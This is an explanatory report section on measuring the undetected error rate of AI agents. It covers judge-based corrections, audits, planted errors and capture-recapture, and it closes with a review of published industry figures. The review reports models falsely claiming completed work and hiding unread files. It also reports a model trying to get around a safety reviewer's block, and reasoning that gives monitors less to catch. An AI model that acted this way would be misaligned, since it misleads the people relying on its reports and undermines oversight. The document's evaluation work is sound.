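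The judge's sensitivity and specificity must also be estimated. If people label 100 wrong and 100 right outputs to do this, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31% for the raw error rate. Having the judge label a million outputs would narrow this only to about 10% to 30%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. If people instead labelled 200 random outputs and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 15% to 26%. This would also take less labelling, because people would have to label many more than 200 outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

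So the correction can be a poor use of human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of model and judge. Even with unlimited judge labels, the correction needed fewer human labels than a random audit for only six pairs, and for none on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. With a judge that has 95% sensitivity and specificity, though, the correction would need just over a third as many human labels as a random audit in the 1,000-output example.

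The correction fails when a judge flags nothing. With the rates above, a flag rate of zero gives an error rate of −20%, which is impossible and suggests that the assumed rates are wrong. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the ordering agent whose release gate passed every conversation. They conclude that the true error rate cannot be estimated from a gate that flags nothing. This is right if nobody has shown that the gate can catch errors. But if a judge had a proven sensitivity of 61% and never raised a false alarm, finding no errors in 1,000 outputs would put the error rate below about 0.5%.

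A more common mistake is to measure the judge's accuracy on one set of outputs and use it on another. Suppose the operator measured the check's sensitivity as 80% on an older agent that made obvious mistakes. The formula would then give a raw error rate of 14.6% instead of 20%, and undetected errors on 2.9% of tasks instead of 7.8%. This is a realistic worry because stronger agents tend to make errors that are harder to spot.

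Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge accuracy figures can make the comparison between them less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same accuracy figures put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Measuring the judge separately on each model avoided this false conclusion, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to tell which model was better.

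False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and the judge mistakenly flags one correct output in 1,000, about half of its flags are false. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge mainly to avoid false alarms. They apply the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They measure the judge's accuracy on items sampled the same way as the daily sample. Measuring a very low false-alarm rate requires labelling many correct outputs.

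### Combining judge labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge to adjust a human audit. It requires a random sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

Suppose the judge has labelled all 1,000 outputs and people have labelled 200 of them. People found errors in 46 of the 200 (23%) and the judge flagged 48 (24%), so the judge overstated the sample's error rate by one percentage point. The judge flagged 20.2% of all 1,000 outputs, and subtracting one point gives an estimate of 19.2%.

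This version trusts the judge's flag rate completely apart from the average mistake. A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human figure and moves only part of the way:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample).

The sample seems to contain too many suspicious outputs, since the judge flagged 24% of it compared with 20.2% overall, so the formula lowers the human figure. λ should be larger when the judge is better. For the judge in the example, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives 23% − 1.9%, or 21.1%. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is the human figure. The Rogan-Gladen formula has no such safeguard, since it divides by *J*.

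Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on human preferences between pairs of chatbots, with human labels for 10% of the cases. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 35 to 44 percentage points wide with basic prediction-powered inference, 27 to 30 with PPI++, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be much use. Each estimate used only 41 to 49 human labels, but by a standard approximation those labels alone would have given intervals at most 23 to 26 points wide. With judges this weak (*J* between 0.14 and 0.46), the judge's labels apparently added nothing.

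The example's judge is slightly better. With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ would make an estimate from 200 human labels about as precise as one from 270 human labels alone, while the basic version would barely improve precision.

For prediction-powered inference, the human labels must be a random sample of the outputs being measured. Suppose they date from a month when the agent was wrong 10% of the time, and it is now wrong 20% of the time. In the old data the judge would have flagged 15.1% of outputs, which is 5.1 points too many. It now flags 20.2%, and subtracting 5.1 points gives an estimate of 15.1%, well below the true 20%. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan-Gladen still gives the right answer if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Rogan-Gladen is therefore more suitable for old labels, and prediction-powered inference for fresh random ones.

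Neither method can get more information from the original check once reviewers have examined everything it flagged. The check gave the same verdict to all 798 outputs it passed, so its verdicts can't show which of them are wrong. The operator would need to run a second judge on the passed outputs and have people label a random sample of them.

### Planting known errors

An operator can also insert errors on purpose and count how many the check catches. The operator mixes these wrong outputs with real ones, using no marking the check can detect, records which of them the check flags, and removes all the inserted errors before release.

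If the check catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If it also catches 122 natural errors, and those are 80% of the total, then there are about 153 natural errors and the check missed about 31 of them.

In the example, the real number is 78. The check catches only 61% of natural errors, so the planted ones must have been easier to find. The interval of 67% to 89% does not include the true rate because it allows for chance but not for a difference between planted and natural errors.

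*Fidelity Is Not Enough* reports that its detector found all 32 completed silent failures planted in runs by GPT-5.1 and all 21 in runs by Qwen3.6-27B. But the failures were planted by withholding exactly the tools that the detector's rules look for, so the paper describes the perfect score as true "by construction" and limited to faults of that kind.

The best errors to plant are probably those that earlier audits found in passed outputs, because they have already escaped a check once. But if the developers have since changed the check to catch those errors, they become too easy to catch again. Planted errors are still useful for showing a check's limits, because a check that misses most of the obvious ones is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

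### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same outputs separately will usually find different sets of errors, and the overlap indicates how many both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, then 30 errors are half of the total, which must be 60. In general,

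total = (errors found by first × errors found by second) / errors found by both.

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen.

This assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the outputs also contained 30 errors that neither reviewer could have recognised, the formula would still give 60 when the real total was 90.

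Two LLM judges would make the problem worse. Suppose each catches 61% of the 200 errors in the example, and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured among nine judges. Each finds 122 errors, about 93 of which the other also finds. The formula gives an estimated total of 160 errors, with 9 missed by both judges, when the true number missed by both is 49.

The estimate is more accurate when the reviewers work in different ways. In Dong's data tables, the conventional program found 92 planted faults and the model found 65, with 45 in common. The formula gives a total of 133 faults, including 21 that both reviewers missed. They actually missed 28.

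The overlap between two reviewers can be small even when they have missed few errors. If one examines only prices and the other only dates, they will have few errors in common and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since two reviewers are unlikely to report the same nonexistent error.

Two people labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common, so together they flagged 16. The formula estimates a total of about 17 (15 × 9 / 8), which suggests they missed at most one. However, they worked from the same transcripts and written definitions, so both would have missed any defect that does not show in a transcript.

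### Waiting for errors to surface

Some errors become apparent later, for example when a customer disputes a payment, a traveller finds no reservation at the gate, or a developer reverses a code change. An operator can follow a fixed group of passed outputs for a set period and count such events.

Breast cancer screening has a well-established way to estimate undetected errors. A woman whose scan looks clear doesn't usually get a biopsy, so screening programmes count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. There were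 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18) met the trial's requirement that AI support be no more than 20% worse.

Interval cancers can also be used to calculate sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. With 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, sensitivity with AI support was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, which matches the trial's figure. Sensitivity with standard reading was 73.8%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused harm, finding them raises sensitivity without preventing any harm.

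An interval cancer is not necessarily one that a radiologist missed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme. Only 37 scans (31%) showed visible signs of cancer. Likewise, a disputed booking may have been correct when the agent made it and become wrong when the airline changed its schedule. Someone therefore has to examine each late problem to decide whether the agent caused it.

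For agents, the more serious problem is that many errors are never discovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working agent system, acknowledges that its records contain only failures that were eventually discovered. The longest-lasting failures are missing, so the average time to discovery looks shorter than it is. Recent outputs also look better than old ones because there has been less time to discover their errors. Operators should therefore compare groups of outputs at the same number of days after they were produced.

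Delayed outcomes also arrive too late to inform many decisions. The MASAI trial finished recruiting in December 2022, and *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. An agent's errors usually surface faster, but its developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can establish ground truth for a few hundred outputs | Random audit | Every passed output has the same chance of selection | Auditors drop the cases they cannot settle |
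| Errors are rare, and some signal shows where they are likely | Unequal sampling with reweighting | Every output has a known chance of selection above zero | One heavily weighted case dominates |
| A good judge has labelled everything, and only older human labels exist | Rogan-Gladen | The judge is as accurate now as it was on the labelled outputs | New errors are harder to spot, so the estimate is too low |
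| A judge has labelled everything, and people can label a new random sample | Prediction-powered inference | Human labels come from the outputs in question | Old labels pull the estimate towards the old error rate |
| An operator wants to test a check before relying on it | Planted errors | Planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones | Planted errors are too easy, so the estimate is too low |
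| Two reviewers have examined the same outputs | Capture-recapture | Each finds errors independently of the other | Shared blind spots make the estimate too low |
| Wrong outputs eventually cause visible problems | Delayed outcomes | Errors surface within the follow-up period | Many never surface, and the result comes late |

A random audit is the best default because the operator can control whether its main assumption holds. At $5 per review, auditing 200 outputs costs $1,000. If an audit needs a specialist or a reconstruction of the whole system, it can cost many times more, and the other methods become more attractive. Most of those methods still need an occasional audit to test their assumptions. For example, only an audit of passed outputs can show whether planted errors resemble the natural ones that get through.

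### When the auditors are wrong too

All these methods treat somebody's verdict as ground truth, but auditors also make mistakes. Suppose an auditor recognises 90% of wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects 2% of right ones. If 10% of passed outputs are wrong, the measured rate will average 10.8%, which is close to the true rate. If 1% are wrong, it will average 2.9%, and if 0.1% are wrong, 2.1%. Such an auditor can't measure rates far below 2%, even by checking more outputs.

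A false-alarm rate of 2% is not unusually high. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers with policy experts in two areas. Using the majority verdict of three reviewers instead of one reviewer's verdict lowered the false-alarm rate by 1.9 percentage points in one area and 1.3 in the other. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of acceptable items in the first area and 1.3% in the second.

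Having a second person check every alleged error removes many false alarms and takes little work, because there are few alleged errors to check. In one batch of conversations with the ordering agent, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each one, and that reviewer confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22.

But rechecking only the alleged errors misses any that the first auditor overlooked, just as checking only flagged outputs misses errors in the unflagged ones. The operator should also send a random sample of the outputs that auditors judged correct for a second audit.

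An audit can greatly underestimate the error rate if auditors overlook errors. In the coding experiment described earlier, people fixed only 39% of silent defects. If auditors recognised the same share, 20 errors found in 200 outputs would mean that about 51 were wrong, or 26% instead of 10%. At that detection rate, finding no errors in 300 outputs would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.6% instead of 1%. Auditors should catch more errors if they can query the database or run tests that the agent never saw, rather than judging the work by reading it.

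Some disagreements are about what counts as an error. At Pinterest, experts who reviewed the judge's false alarms typically found that the content was borderline rather than harmless. If an audit of 200 outputs finds 20 clear errors and 6 that competent auditors dispute, the error rate is 10% under a lenient definition and 13% under a strict one. Auditing more outputs won't settle which definition is right, so the operator needs to write a rule for borderline cases before the audit.

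## How are escalations and undetected errors tracked and reported in use?

An operator's software can count escalations automatically, but finding undetected errors takes an audit. The escalation rate is therefore the easiest figure to report each month, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

### When escalations halve

Suppose an agent drafts an output for each of 10,000 tasks a month. It escalates 2,000 drafts in the first month and 1,000 in the second. The agent may have improved, or it may have become less cautious. The table shows an example of each. As before, a review costs $5, an error costs $100, and reviewers catch every error in the drafts they review.

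| | First month | Second month, bolder agent | Second month, better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 1,400 | 1,400 | 700 |
| Drafts escalated | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts among those escalated | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Outputs passed without review | 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong outputs among those passed | 400 | 900 | 200 |
| Error rate among passed outputs | 5% | 10% | 2.2% |
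| Cost of reviews and errors | $50,000 | $95,000 | $25,000 |

The bolder agent makes as many mistakes as before but escalates half as often, which cuts review costs by $5,000 and raises error costs by $50,000. The better agent makes half as many mistakes, so both costs fall.

In both cases, reviewers receive 1,000 drafts and find that half are wrong. The cases differ only in the 9,000 outputs that nobody reviewed, so the operator cannot tell them apart without an audit.

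Escalations can also fall because the tasks got easier or someone changed a setting. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, so a classifier now reviews commands that users previously had to approve. A chart of approval requests would probably show a sharp drop that month even if the model had not changed.

### A minimum report

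Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions and documented evidence. A short report can cover all three, as in the example below for the bolder agent's second month.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of an error | The booking differs from the customer's request or breaks a fare rule |
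| Coverage | 9,000 of 10,000 tasks (90%) |
| Escalations that were needed | 540 of 1,000 (54%): 500 wrong drafts and 40 correct ones that required a person's approval |
| Error rate among passed outputs | 10%, from 20 errors in a random audit of 200 (95% interval 6.6% to 14.9%) |
| Severity | 15 minor errors, 4 costly ones and 1 that nobody can reverse |
| Time to discovery | After 30 days, nobody had noticed 17 of the 20 errors |
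| Versions | Model, prompt, tools, check and audit rules, with the date of each change |

An escalation can be needed even if the reviewer changes nothing, as when an agent prepares a correct payment that it has no authority to make. If a report counted escalations as needed only when the reviewer corrected the draft, such an agent would look too cautious. Pan and colleagues count a justified escalation as reliable behaviour but a late one as a failure, so the report should list late escalations separately.

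The severity figures are much less certain than the overall error rate. One irreversible error in 200 outputs implies an estimate of about 45 among the 9,000 that passed, but the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 250. If irreversible errors matter most, the operator needs to audit a larger share of the actions that could cause them and reweight the results.

To measure time to discovery without leaving out errors nobody has found, the operator can audit some outputs 30 days after release and check whether anyone has already reported each error. Errors in these outputs may go uncorrected for a month, so a shorter wait is better where mistakes do more damage.

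The report needs version details because a reported figure can change even when the agent has not. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the hallucination rate listed for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. The older model's listed rate went from about three times the newer one's to almost five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

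Changing a test can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a safety reviewer blocks an agent's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs in the original test and 7.3% in an updated version.

### Tracking the error rate over time

The most useful routine is to audit a random sample of passed outputs every week or month under the same rules. The sample has to be large enough to detect a change. The next table gives the approximate chance that comparing two months' audits would reveal a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10%, at the 5% significance level.

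| Outputs audited each month | Expected errors before | Expected errors after | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 15% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 48% |
| 435 | 22 | 44 | 80% |

With 50 audits a month, the operator would usually miss a change that nearly doubles total costs. Changes are even harder to detect when errors are rare. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1% with the same 80% chance would take about 4,700 audits a month.

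A control chart uses more of the history. It plots each month's audited error rate against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. If the usual error rate is *p* and each audit covers *n* outputs, the limits are

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a 5% error rate and 200 audits a month, the upper limit is 9.6%, so 20 errors in a month trigger an alarm. If the true rate is still 5%, a false alarm occurs about once in 375 months. If it has doubled to 10%, the chance of an alarm is about 53% each month, and the average wait for one is roughly two months.

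The chart can miss a smaller rise that persists. Suppose four monthly audits find 15, 17, 16 and 18 errors. None reaches 20, but the total is 66 errors in 800 outputs, or 8.3%, which is above the 7.3% upper limit for a sample of that size. A cumulative-sum chart is designed to detect this pattern by adding up each month's excess over a reference value.

These limits assume independent errors, but Pan and colleagues warn that failures in the field often cluster. If clustering doubles the variance of the monthly counts, the upper limit in the example should be 11.5% instead of 9.6%. An operator who kept the 9.6% limit would get too many false alarms.

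Operators need to measure an agent again after changing its model, prompt or tools. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so operators should document each change and retest whatever it affects. They also treat every update that a self-modifying system keeps as a new version. Operators can run a fixed set of test tasks before a change and audit more outputs than usual in the weeks after it. Pooling audits from before and after the change would hide its effect.

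Different types of task also need separate series. Suppose 2% of an agent's passed bookings and 14% of its passed refunds are wrong. If a quarter of the passed outputs are refunds, the overall error rate is 5%. If half are refunds, the overall rate is 8%, although the agent is no worse at either task. A shift towards easy bookings can also hide a rise in the error rate for refunds.

Each series needs its own audits. If an operator divides 200 audits equally among ten task types, each type gets 20. Even if 10% of a type's passed outputs were wrong, its 20 audits would find no errors about one time in eight. Tracking the two or three types whose errors do the most damage separately and combining the rest is probably better.

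### What companies publish

Several companies have published figures on agents in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code and the interface through which other companies use Claude. Its follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), estimates how often Claude Code sessions succeed. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) includes data on customer service agents. The table lists some of their results alongside figures from Anthropic's August announcement on auto mode and OpenAI's system card.

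| Source | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | New users interrupt Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9% | Activity |
| Anthropic, June | 28–33% of sessions reach "verified success" if the user has at least intermediate expertise | Signs of success in the transcript |
| Anthropic, August | Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode | Harm in sessions that a safety system had already flagged |
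| Salesforce | Agents pass 32% of customer service chats to a person | Activity |
| OpenAI, unavailable search tool | GPT-6 Astra failed to mention that the tool was unavailable in 1.6% of cases | Misleading reports in an artificial test |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | A monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks | Problems that the monitor detected |

None of these is a rate of undetected errors in ordinary use. The August figures concern actual harm, but they leave out every session that the safety system failed to flag. OpenAI's search test has an independent standard, because the researchers know the tool is unavailable, but it covers only one artificial situation.

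In the February study, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval (11%). A total count of stops therefore mixes ordinary consultation with stops that prevent an unauthorised action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

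Experienced users also let Claude run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Together with the higher interruption rate, this suggests that with experience, users move from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in. It does not show whether they catch more errors that way. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This pattern resembles the better agent in the two-month example, but Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

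Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 sessions shifted the focus from interruptions to outcomes. It counts a session as a verified success if a classifier judges that it succeeded and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching code commit or the user's confirmation. This is stricter than accepting the agent's closing message. But Luo and colleagues found that, among agents' first complete solutions, nearly half of those that passed the agent's own check were wrong, so some verified successes may be undetected errors. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe what happened after the sessions, including whether anyone used the code.

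Salesforce reports that its escalation rate held steady at 32% while the number of customer service chats grew enormously, and that its AI agents "consistently solved 7 out of 10" chats without human help. The two figures add up to about 100%, so Salesforce seems to count every chat that was not escalated as solved. Chats in which the customer gave up or accepted a wrong answer would then count as solved. If 10% of the unescalated chats ended with a wrong answer, the agents would have solved about 61% of all chats instead of 68%.

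The sample may also be unusually favourable because it includes only businesses that had agents in production every month from February 2025 to April 2026. A company that abandoned its agent because of errors would not appear. The average agent went from two skills to six over 2025, so the same escalation rate may cover harder work. Willing (2026), in *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption Is Accelerating*, makes the related point that unclear measures of success could determine whether wider use improves customer experiences.

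### False completion in system cards

Developers describe a model's tests and risks in system cards. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

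Such scores depend heavily on the definition. In Smyth and colleagues' own test, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8% of runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models. In another 54%, it left files unread and did not disclose this. Its reports were therefore misleading in 62% of runs, the same rate as for Claude Sonnet 5, which made false claims in 48%. A card that scored only explicit claims would make Grok look far more honest than Sonnet.

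OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes two tests of this kind. One measures how often an agent's final message after coding work contains misleading statements, such as false reports of completed actions or verification. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in ordinary use. In the other test, the model is given work that requires a search tool when none is available. Sol failed to admit that it lacked the tool in 77.8% of cases, and Astra in 1.6%.

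OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, using simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged low-severity problems, which include overclaiming success, on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. It flagged severe problems 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

A fall in flags is as ambiguous as a fall in escalations. The monitor judged each task from the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning. If the monitor caught Astra's severe problems only half as often as Sol's, Astra's 34 flags would correspond to 68 at Sol's detection rate, and most of the difference would disappear. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other tests, so part of the improvement is probably real. Finding out how much would require auditing a random sample of the tasks that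 the monitor did not flag.

The same caution applies to very small percentages. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that certain unwanted behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only the cases that monitoring detected, so the true rate also depends on how many it missed.

### What official rules require

The European Union, the United States and Singapore all have rules or guidance relevant to these measurements, but none of the provisions described here requires operators to measure the rate of undetected errors.

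The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a binding requirement. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and therefore don't cover many agents that book travel or write code. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can override or stop them and stay alert to automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

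The Act does not specify which accuracy metric to declare. In the first month of the example above, a provider could correctly report that 86% of drafts were right or that 95% of passed outputs were right, but only the second figure measures the accuracy of what recipients get.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, so the deadline does not apply to undetected errors. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so providers need to check which timetable is in force.

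In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Pan and colleagues describe its four functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, with testing and monitoring as part of measuring. A newer NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, sets out four stages of evaluation: stating the objectives, building tests for the context, applying the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. An operator could use either to organise an audit of passed outputs.

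Pan and colleagues also point out that public accounts of AI incidents rarely record how much the system was used. Ten reported failures could come from a thousand tasks or ten million. They recommend that incident registries publish a measure of use, such as task-hours or tool calls, because readers need one to calculate a failure rate. That rate would still omit failures that nobody discovered.

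Singapore's guidance on agentic AI, which is also voluntary, advises regular audits of whether human oversight still works. This is the closest of these provisions to the standing audit described above, but it covers only the reviewers' work, not the outputs that the agent never sends them.
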